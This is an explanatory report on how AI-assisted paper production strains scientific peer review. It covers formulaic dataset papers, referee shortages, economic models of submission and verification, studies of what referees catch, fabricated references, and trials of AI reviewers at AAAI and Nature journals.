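The journal coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The average load on each referee stayed about the same. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), the editor-in-chief, Lamar Pierce, argues that journals should design a new system instead of adjusting the present one.

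### Thousands of papers from a few health datasets

Data from a large, well-run survey are also a sign of serious work, and authors can now use such data for free. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines roughly 10,000 people in each two-year round, and its latest round recorded more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software loads them directly into a statistics program. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* notes that such databases can give a paper "instant credibility."

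An author can pick two variables, such as a blood marker and an illness, test whether they are associated, and write up the result if they are. With 700 variables, there are 244,650 possible pairs. Researchers usually call an association statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. So even if all the variables were unrelated, about 12,000 pairs would pass the test.

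*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports 341 papers of this kind in 147 journals. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The search was deliberately narrow, so the true number is probably higher.

Twenty-eight of the papers linked some factor to depression. Each reported a significant result, and none allowed for the other 27. Suchak and colleagues treated them as a single large search and applied a standard adjustment, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. If *m* is the number of tests, the correction multiplies the *i*-th smallest *p* value by

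(*m* / *i*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*).

For 28 tests, the sum in the second bracket is 3.93. A paper linking depression to muscle mass had reported *p* = 0.008, well below the usual limit of 0.05. This was the 15th smallest of the 28 *p* values, so the corrected value is 0.008 × 28/15 × 3.93, or 0.059, which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 results remained significant after the correction.

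The correction does not prove the other 15 wrong, and a surviving association may still have nothing to do with what causes depression. If anything, the test was lenient, because it counted only published associations, and nobody knows how many others researchers tried and dropped. Other evidence also suggests that researchers searched for a result. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the years for which NHANES had data. Two of the 14 examined the same link with diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020.

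A referee may find little wrong with one of these manuscripts, because the data are real and the statistical method is standard. The fault appears only when someone compares the paper with dozens of others, or knows which analyses the authors left out. Reviewing papers one at a time is therefore a poor way to find it, and more time would not help much unless the referee used it to search for similar papers.

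Some papers even repeat each other. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers, in 112 journals, that examined the same factor and the same outcome as at least one other paper. Three of these pairings had six papers each. The number of repeats rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. These repeats don't count as replications, because every paper uses the same survey.

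The pattern goes well beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and found nine that showed signs of being exploited by paper mills. These included UK Biobank and the Global Burden of Disease Study, which estimates the toll of illness around the world. The number of papers using those nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than earlier trends predicted. Some of that excess may be sound research. The Global Burden of Disease Study already publishes huge tables of results, and in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, the journal's editors ask how far an extract from those tables is original research.

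The evidence that AI caused this growth is circumstantial. Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI text, but infer AI's role from the timing and from how easily software can automate each step. Much of the data-extraction software does not need a language model. But the effect on journals is clear. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed processes at some journals. Spick and colleagues say publishers now discourage submissions that use open health datasets.

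Such a policy saves editors time but also penalises researchers who use the data carefully. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for judging medical evidence, suggests looking instead for formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, missing corrections for multiple tests and study plans that were not registered in advance. These signs take longer to check than a dataset's name, and authors may learn to avoid the easier ones, starting with formulaic titles.

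### Referees who decline

Papers that get past the editor need referees, and a growing share of invitations to review fail. According to figures collected by Achim, 56% of invitations at six ecology and evolution journals led to a completed review in 2003, compared with 37% in 2015. On a major manuscript-handling system, referees accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Editors using that system therefore needed, on average, between two and three invitations for each acceptance in 2018 and between four and five in 2024.

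This decline began long before ChatGPT. Referees still agreed to roughly as many reviews as before, or somewhat more, because invitations on the manuscript-handling system more than doubled over about the same period while the share accepted fell by half. But the number of reviews they agreed to did not keep up with the number editors wanted. Editors sent some of the extra invitations only because earlier ones had failed. The trend is also not universal, since Bergstrom and Gross cite one study that found no growing shortage.

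Journals were already short of willing referees when AI-assisted papers began to arrive. In an interview with UW News, Bergstrom and Gross list several causes unrelated to AI. Commercial publishers have launched many new journals, so a rejected paper can always go somewhere else, where it needs new referees. Research communities have become larger and less close-knit, and people volunteer less readily for strangers. Many researchers also cut back on unpaid work during the pandemic and have not fully returned to it.

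### How more submissions can lead to worse reviews

Overload could slow a journal down. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, think it will also make reviews worse, and that worse reviews will attract still more submissions. Their model applies the choice described earlier, between a selective journal and a large one that accepts everything else, to a whole research community rather than a single author.

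Each author has one finished paper. True quality follows a bell curve across papers, with a standard deviation of 1. Each author has a private impression of their paper's quality, which equals the true quality plus a random error. Ranking authors by this impression gives each a position *q* between 0 (the least confident) and 1 (the most confident). Submitting to the selective journal imposes a burden *c* on the author, including the wait, and publication there brings an extra reward *v*.

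Referees give each submitted paper a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, which is larger when reviews are noisier. The journal has room for a fixed share *k* of all papers and accepts those whose scores exceed a cut-off. The chance that it accepts a paper from the author at position *q*, written *a*(*q*), rises with *q* because more confident authors usually have better papers.

Two conditions determine what happens. Authors submit as long as the expected reward covers the cost, so the least confident author who submits, at position *m*, just breaks even:

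*v* · *a*(*m*) = *c*.

The journal also fills its pages, so the accepted papers from everyone above *m* must add up to its capacity:

∫ *a*(*q*) d*q* = *k*, taken from *q* = *m* to *q* = 1.

Referees have to read the share 1 − *m* of all papers. Suppose the journal has room for 20% of papers, the reward is five times the cost, and the authors' and referees' errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The least confident author who submits then has a 20% chance of acceptance, and solving the second condition shows that about 55% of authors submit. Changing the cost or the referees' accuracy gives these shares:

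| | Referees' error of 1 | Referees' error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is 5 times the cost | 55% | 66% |
| Reward is 10 times the cost | 74% | 90% |

Noisier reviews attract more submissions because they give a weak paper a better chance relative to a strong one. Authors also submit more when submitting takes less effort. If AI halves that effort, the share of authors who submit rises from 55% to 74%, and referees have about a third more papers to read. Editors must then ask good referees to do more or turn to less suitable ones. If reviews become noisier as a result, more authors submit and the load grows again. In the worst case this cycle would continue until everybody submits everything, but Bergstrom and Gross consider that unlikely.

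The strength of the loop depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the load rises, which nobody has measured. In one illustration, Bergstrom and Gross set the referees' error to 0.25 plus the square root of the share of papers under review. With that formula, halving the cost of submitting raises submissions to about 76%, only two points more than if reviews had stayed equally accurate, so nearly all of the increase comes from the lower cost itself. If the error doubled instead, the share would reach 90%. The model establishes the direction of the effect, and the overload could be serious even if the loop is weak.

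Resubmission adds to referees' work. When Bergstrom and Gross replace the one selective journal with several equal ones, the bar at each journal rises and fewer authors think it worth submitting at all. But those who do submit can try again after a rejection, and in the paper's example the total number of reviews goes up. The published papers also get better, which benefits readers.

In an extreme version, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can submit to as many journals as they like. Only authors whose papers deserve a place then submit, and all their papers are eventually accepted. Refereeing still matters, but only because it makes acceptance too unlikely for other authors to bother submitting. AI-assisted authors are a long way from this case, because someone who has barely read the manuscript has little private knowledge of its quality.

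Desk rejection can interrupt the loop, as it seems to have done at *Organization Science*. In the model with one journal, desk rejection helps authors, readers and referees, provided the editor's first impression is informative. But if many journals share referees, each gets the full benefit of a review while tiring the referee harms all of them, so each rejects too few papers at the desk.

The model fixes the number of papers and their quality, so it leaves out the most direct effect of AI. If authors write more papers and the journal does not grow, its capacity *k* falls as a share of the total. No one has tested the whole loop. Submissions are rising and invitations to review fail more often, but this does not show that reports have become less accurate, or that authors have noticed and changed where they submit. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, lists slower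 and less accurate decisions among the harms of AI-driven submissions. The loop would have to start with a heavier load on each referee, but at *Organization Science*, at least, new recruits kept that load steady.

### Why an ideal editor could still fall behind

A journal with enough referees would escape the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe, but it would still face the problem that Achim models in *The Verification Bottleneck*. This problem arises because the editor loses needed information when papers become easy to produce. It occurs even if the number of researchers is fixed and the editor makes the best possible use of every hour of refereeing.

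In Achim's model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor does not. The editor can see a paper's scope, roughly how much the researchers have attempted, and decides in advance how closely referees will examine papers of each scope. The editor aims to maximise verified knowledge, the scientific contribution that review is expected to establish. An hour of refereeing establishes more when the research is good, so the editor would like to direct scrutiny towards strong researchers.

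Weak researchers would like that scrutiny too, because in the model it raises the expected value of whatever they submit. The editor has to make it unprofitable for them to imitate the strong. With two kinds of researcher, this requires

(value to a weak researcher of the strong researcher's treatment) − (value of their own treatment) ≤ (extra cost to them of producing the larger scope).

AI shrinks the right-hand side. The editor can restore it by demanding more from strong researchers, but then referees have more to read. In Achim's running example, the effort of producing a paper rises with the square of its scope. If AI cuts that effort to a quarter, a paper needs twice the scope to be as hard to imitate as before. Editors and referees do something similar when they respond to easy analysis by asking for more experiments, more checks and longer appendices.

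The editor can also reduce the left-hand side by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more, but this wastes referees' time in another way. Once papers are easy enough to produce, the editor may do best to treat both groups alike and stop trying to tell them apart.

Achim proves that once technology passes some level, making papers even easier to produce never increases the knowledge that a fixed amount of refereeing can establish, and may reduce it. Referees in the model make this decline worse, because they volunteer less time when they expect an average hour of reviewing to establish less. Under additional conditions, both refereeing time and verified knowledge keep falling as papers get easier to produce, while under others the decline stops once the editor treats everyone alike.

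If the editor could observe quality directly, nobody could gain by imitation. Cheaper production would then leave verified knowledge unchanged or raise it, because more researchers would find it worthwhile to take on good projects. The same improvement in AI can therefore help or harm depending on what an editor can learn before sending a paper to referees. A partial signal also helps, as long as authors cannot fake it. So does anything that reduces the time needed to check a paper, such as an automatic test of its code or a formally verified proof. (Submission fees can replace the lost deterrent too, and a later section deals with them.)

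This result depends on several assumptions. Achim assumes that AI reduces the effort of producing a paper but not the time needed to referee it. That is realistic when a referee has to judge whether an experiment makes sense, but not when a computer can do part of the checking. Achim also assumes that the editor follows an announced rule perfectly. Perhaps the least realistic assumption for the flood of NHANES papers is that authors want closer scrutiny because it can establish the value of their work. A paper mill wants its papers accepted and would prefer to avoid scrutiny. A model with such authors would need a different account of whom the editor is trying to deter and how.

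The evidence for the model concerns its premises, not its conclusion. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found suggests that one visible sign of quality has lost its value. Achim also cites a survey in which referees named a paper's likely contribution to its field as a leading reason for accepting an invitation to review. Another study Achim cites, by Galdin and Silbert, found that AI had made it harder for employers to identify stronger workers from tailored job applications. No one has measured verified knowledge at a journal before and after AI, and the theorem does not establish how cheap papers must become before that knowledge starts to decline. A decline would not necessarily leave society worse off, because cheaper research frees money and time for other uses.

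## What referees catch and what they miss

Achim's editor rations refereeing because each hour of it is supposed to establish something about a paper. Medical editors have tested how much refereeing establishes by inserting known errors into manuscripts and counting how many the referees reported.

### Planted errors

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied mentioned two on average. According to Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, 16% of the referees found none and 10% found four or more. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports changed the number of weaknesses they found.

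In a later, larger trial at the same journal, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 referees three papers each, with nine major and five minor errors of method in every paper. Referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which can invalidate the whole result. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other referees.

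Some of these referees received training between papers, either in person or from a self-taught package. They then found more major errors than untrained referees, but the advantage had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes preprints and open review in biology. Training also barely changed how long referees spent reviewing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, gives averages of 117 minutes for trained referees and 109 for the others. At that pace, three referees together spend about six hours on a paper during a review that lasts months.

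Trisha Greenhalgh, now a professor at Oxford, unknowingly refereed a paper in one of the *BMJ*'s tests and thinks the counts are misleading. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls listing three fatal flaws, telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering a fuller list, which they did not request. A referee who stops after three fatal flaws has done the job but is counted as missing five others. This is a good objection to the averages, but it doesn't account for referees who missed the biased randomisation and did not recommend rejection. Referees also miss faults that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

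Journals use several referees partly for this reason. If each one notices a given major error with a probability of 2.58/9, or 29%, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three notices it is

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ = 64%.

The true figure is probably lower, because all three referees will find the easy errors and all three will miss some others. So a typical panel would miss at least a third of major errors, although catching just one might be enough to get the paper rejected.

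### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested how far a paper's fate depends on who happens to referee it. They gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and the chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers. These figures come from Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*:

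| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Papers not accepted that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers over four months. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if different people had reviewed them. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

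Most of this disagreement was about merit. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work that had done the same thing. But of the 203 disputed papers, the chairs rejected only four because one committee had found a fatal flaw in a paper the other had accepted, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The experiment cannot measure how many errors both committees missed, because those papers count as agreements.

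Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, split each referee's score into three parts:

score = quality that all referees see + this referee's general leniency + this referee's own opinion of the paper.

With leniency removed, the other two parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27 in the model's units). So about half of the remaining variation comes from opinions that other referees do not share.

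Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the papers had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, referees' scores had almost no relationship to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They conclude that the review identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect, and citations don't prove that a result is correct. Still, the finding fits the view that referees are more useful for excluding weak work than for ranking the rest.

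Journal referees seem no more consistent than conference referees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an analysis that found an average agreement of 0.17 among journal referees, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Bergstrom and Gross warned that overloaded referees would become less accurate, but these conferences show little sign of that so far. Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, while disagreement stayed about the same. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to simulate what a second committee would have decided. ICLR's submissions grew 24-fold from 2017 to 2025, but the simulated disagreement stayed at roughly 20–25%, with no robust trend. The method somewhat understates disagreement. It predicts 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, whereas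 the experiment found 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

Both conferences recruited referees as they grew, so each referee's load may not have risen enough to start the cycle. The estimates also end before the latest jump in submissions. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions for 2026, about two-thirds more than the year before, with 18,054 referees writing about four reviews each.

Even if committees disagree no more often than before, their disagreement can become a bigger problem as papers get easier to produce. Based on the 2021 figures, a new committee would be expected to accept about 15 of every 100 papers that another committee had not accepted. This gives a researcher with one good paper a fair second chance, but it also lets somebody who can generate 100 papers of that standard get about 15 published without improving any.

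### What changes between preprint and publication

If refereeing repairs papers, the published version should differ from the preprint. In *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018), Klein and colleagues compared preprints from arXiv and bioRxiv with their published versions and found very little difference in the text. Comparing wording can miss important changes, though, since moving a decimal point barely alters the text but may reverse a conclusion.

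Among studies that compare preprints with their journal versions, *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* (Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues, 2020) has the clearest result on delay. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues checked biomedical papers for details that readers need, such as exact *p* values, the source of materials and whether researchers knew which treatment each animal had received. The journal versions reported 4.7 percentage points more of these details than the preprints, but papers that took longer to get from preprint to journal did not improve more. The evaluators could usually recognise a journal article by its layout, which may have influenced their answers. They also measured how complete the reporting was, not whether the research was sound.

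Conclusions seldom change much outside COVID-19 research. Of the non-COVID abstracts that Brierley and colleagues compared, 36.1% had no meaningful change, and most of the rest had only minor ones. Across their whole sample, about 23% of papers gained or lost significant content in the figures, so referees or authors sometimes wanted new material. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* (Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues, 2023) followed 87 preprints on preventing diseases other than COVID-19. Of the 45 that a journal published within a year, one had a main result that changed by more than a quarter and one had a substantially different conclusion. The 42 that had not appeared in a journal by then may include the worst preprints.

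Preprints from another health emergency, the 2022 mpox outbreak, changed more. *An evaluation of the preprints* followed 60 studies from the start of the outbreak and found that 44 had altered some aspect of their methods by publication. Of the 36 that reported statistical analyses, 15 had changed them. Researchers in a hurry may have posted these papers at an earlier stage than usual, and some changes may reflect new patients rather than referees' comments. None of the comparisons can separate changes referees asked for from those authors would have made anyway.

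### AI-generated papers under review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop at ICLR 2025 that welcomed negative results. The system proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiments, analyses the results and drafts the manuscript. According to Scientific American, the conference organisers had agreed to the test, and the team withdrew all the papers afterwards.

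One of the three passed. It described how a technique meant to help neural networks generalise had failed. Its referees gave it scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the average of 6.33 was above the average score at which the workshop accepted papers and put it in the top 45% of submissions, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The two rejected papers, listed in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), dealt with mislabelled training data and with detecting crop pests. Sakana's team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

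One acceptance out of three papers is compatible with almost any underlying acceptance rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%). Workshops also set a lower bar than conferences, and their referees disagree enough that another panel could have rejected the same paper. The acceptance was not necessarily a mistake, because an AI-generated report of a failed technique can be correct and useful. The test showed that referees could read a fully AI-generated paper and judge it worth presenting. The system used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which are far behind current models, so the result is best read as a minimum for what AI systems can do now.

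A later comparison covered more systems but did not use human referees for its main scores. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) presents a system that tries to improve on an existing paper. An AI reviewer called DeepReviewer rated the system's papers above those from five earlier systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist. That ranking may be right, but it does not show how often human referees would accept such work.

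Journals have probably run the test unintentionally. The six apparently AI-generated papers that Richard She found in well-known biomedical journals had all passed review. Nobody knows how many similar manuscripts those journals rejected. Some venues have since forbidden such papers. At NeurIPS (2026), the chairs of the position-paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, required submissions to be substantially human-written because AI writing "creates an acute risk for the peer review system."

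### References that do not exist

Fabricated references provide a much larger sample of what gets through. The rates given earlier, which reached one paper in 277 in early 2026, come from a letter that Maxim Topaz and four colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, the audit covered 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical articles. The figures therefore exclude paywalled papers and all other fields. Retraction Watch describes the set more broadly, as papers indexed in PubMed.

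CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains how the team identified fabricated references. Most references in the archive carry a PubMed number that should lead to the cited paper. Software compared the title in each reference with the title stored under that number and, if they did not match, searched for the reference's title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary mistake if the paper was real but the number was wrong. Out of 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

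About 9% of the references the system flagged were false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. It probably missed many, because it skipped references without a PubMed number, and a nonexistent paper has no number of its own.

The rise began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues note that papers drafted with the first widely available chatbots would have started to appear then, after the usual 100 to 200 days in review and production. They could not determine the cause, and they list paper mills and changes in indexing as other possibilities. One pair of authors was linked to 11 papers in a single surgical journal, which together contained 15 fabricated references.

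Some of these reference lists should have looked odd to a specialist. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, each attributed to real urologists and dated 2023 or 2024. A referee in that field might have wondered why so many recent papers by colleagues were unfamiliar. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, with plausible titles and correct formatting, which a referee can't spot without looking them up.

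CIDRAP quotes the letter's observation that about one in four references in medical journals contains some error, which suggests that referees do not normally check them. The average paper in the audit had 51 references. At a minute each, looking them all up would add 51 minutes to a review that takes about two hours, and software could do most of this checking before the paper reached a referee.

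These rates cannot measure how often review fails, because nobody counted the manuscripts that referees or editors stopped. Even in early 2026, more than 99.6% of the papers had no detected fabrication, and a paper with one false reference may still report a genuine result. But the false reference is evidence that nobody, including the authors, read that part of the manuscript carefully. Readers may not learn of the problem. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

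### A wrong idea in a physics journal

A more serious error appeared in *Physics Letters B*. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that the journal had published an article based on an original idea from OpenAI's GPT-5. The article was about whether certain changes to the equations of quantum mechanics would conflict with relativity. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, read it and concluded that the idea was wrong.

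Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* reports the episode and quotes Oppenheim, who expects more "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct." According to a commenter on the post, the paper sets out to prove one thing but applies a criterion that tests for something else. Each line of algebra can then be right even though the conclusion does not follow, and a referee who checks the calculation but not the set-up will approve the paper.

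Physicists disagree about how bad this was. Woit calls the paper nonsense. A commenter who signs as Sabine, and who has not read the paper in detail, considers that harsh and thinks Oppenheim did not mean it. Another commenter complains that the published article acknowledged only minor uses of AI and that Hsu described GPT-5's real role in a separate paper. If so, the referees did not know where the central idea had come from. Knowing might have made them more sceptical, but either way they were supposed to check whether the idea was correct.

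Physics journals published mistaken papers long before AI, and one example cannot establish that they now publish more. The example does suggest that the review needed a few more hours from the right expert, which a longer queue would not have supplied. Oppenheim needed some time with the paper to see the problem, but his criticism appeared within days of Hsu's announcement. The announcement gave experts a reason to look at the paper, and most published papers never get that attention.

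### What more time would and would not catch

Many of the faults described so far are visible in the manuscript. A referee can look up a false reference, redo a derivation or notice that a trial allocated its patients badly. Referees would catch more of these faults if they spent more hours on each review, but giving them more months would help only if they used the time to work, and Carneiro and colleagues' comparison gives no sign that they do. A journal that gave its referees two weeks and persuaded each to spend four hours would probably find more errors than one that gave them six months and got two hours from each.

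Invented data are harder for referees to catch because the evidence is outside the paper. Referees usually see averages, graphs and a description of the method, but seldom the original records, so they have to assume that the experiment took place. *Peer Review* mentions a well-known case in which *Science* published two fraudulent stem cell papers by the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk. If the description is competent and the numbers are consistent, rereading a paper will not reveal that a laboratory never grew the cells.

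Carelessly invented data does leave traces. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper gives their average as 3.47. Their answers would have to add up to 69.4, which is impossible with whole numbers. A referee could find this kind of error with a calculator. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study that applied this check, known as the GRIM test, and found inconsistent averages in about half the psychology articles it tested. Most such inconsistencies are presumably typing or rounding errors.

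AI makes checks for impossible averages less useful against fraud. A person who invents averages by hand may choose impossible ones, but software can generate 20 individual answers first and calculate the average from them, so the numbers are consistent. Raphael Wimmer's made-up experiment had no data, but a more patient cheat could fabricate some. To catch this, a journal would have to ask for evidence from outside the manuscript, such as laboratory records or an independent replication.

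### Authors who expect to be refereed

Defenders of peer review can accept most of these results and still argue that it works, because its main effect comes before submission. Authors who expect experts to read their paper check it more carefully and hold back what they think will fail. Researchers cannot detect this benefit by planting errors in a finished paper.

The preprint comparisons are consistent with the argument. *Predicting substantive biomedical citations without full text* cites a survey in which over 80% of bioRxiv authors reported posting their preprints before they received any reviews. Carneiro and colleagues note that authors commonly post at or before submission. Such a preprint is already written for referees, and it may change little because its authors anticipated what the referees would ask. But it would also change little if referees had no effect at all. Telling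 the two explanations apart would require comparing papers whose authors expected review with similar papers whose authors did not, and none of these studies did that.

Authors respond to what referees might decide. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, they received two sets of reviews and could reply to both. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, where a reply seemed more likely to help. The finding that referees recognise weak papers better than strong ones also supports the argument, since the threat of having poor work rejected should make authors careful.

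Authors' poor judgement of their own papers weakens this defence. At NeurIPS in 2021, the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. Authors with one accepted and one rejected paper thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time. The sample leaves out the most doubtful authors, who did not submit. But those who did submit greatly underestimated the risk of rejection, so it did not deter them, and the screening was left to referees.

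AI weakens the effect further when an author has not read the paper closely enough to have an opinion of it. Someone who spent a year on a study has good reason to fear even a 64% chance that a referee will notice a major error, but someone who generated the study that week can submit it, wait for objections, and correct only what the referees find.

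## Using AI to referee papers

In autumn 2025, AAAI had AI review all 22,977 papers that entered full review for the main track of its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. A human referee may take weeks to get round to two hours of reading. AI could therefore remove most of the wait for objections to a paper that was generated in a week, provided it checks the paper as thoroughly as the human referees it replaces.

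Journals and conferences use AI at several points in peer review. In 2024, NeurIPS used an AI assistant to help authors complete the conference's checklist before review began. ICLR had AI comment on referees' reports, and AAAI placed an AI review beside the human ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the medical journal *NEJM AI* is trying AI reviewers in a process called "Fast Track". Many referees also have AI write their reports without telling anyone.

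### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

AAAI's system read each paper in five stages, looking for faults in the framing of the problem, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the argument and the significance of the result. In two stages it could run code to test the paper's mathematics, and in another it could search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The review was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation.

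The pilot tested whether the AI reviews were worth having. It saved no time, because it didn't replace any referees. Every paper still had at least two human reviews in the first round, and the whole process ran from August to November.

Authors, referees and senior committee members rated individual reviews 5,834 times, and 2,009 of those ratings were of AI reviews. On a five-point scale, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine questions. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

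Referees and senior members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The others may have ignored it, or it may have confirmed what they already thought.

The popularity of AI reviews is weak evidence that they are accurate. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to answer, and only 575 authors rated AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors were also more enthusiastic than referees. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

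Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They had a language model insert 783 faults, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference, and compared the full system with a single request for a review:

| Kind of planted error | Caught by a single request | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
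| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The 64% is not directly comparable with the roughly 29% of planted major errors that the *BMJ*'s referees found in their first paper. *BMJ* editors planted errors of method in medical papers, whereas here one model wrote the errors and another decided whether the review had caught them. The reviewing model may also have seen the correct versions in training, because the original papers were public. The test did not count false alarms either, so a reviewer could score well by objecting to everything.

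The comparison between the two columns is more reliable, because both methods were tested on the same errors. It suggests that the quality of an AI review depends heavily on how it is set up. A referee who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot probably gets results closer to those in the first column.

### Forty-five scientists judge the criticisms

A review can be useful overall and still contain criticisms that are wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore had 45 scientists judge criticisms one by one. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. Of these papers, 73 came from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals; 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health. For every paper, the journal had published the referees' reports and the authors had posted the manuscript as it stood before review,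 so the AI could read the same version as the referees.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed each paper. They could open the supplementary files and any submitted code, and search the web with the publisher's sites blocked. Each could make up to five criticisms and had to quote evidence for them.

A scientist from the paper's subfield decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was also at least marginally significant, the scientist judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. All figures are averages across papers.

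| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

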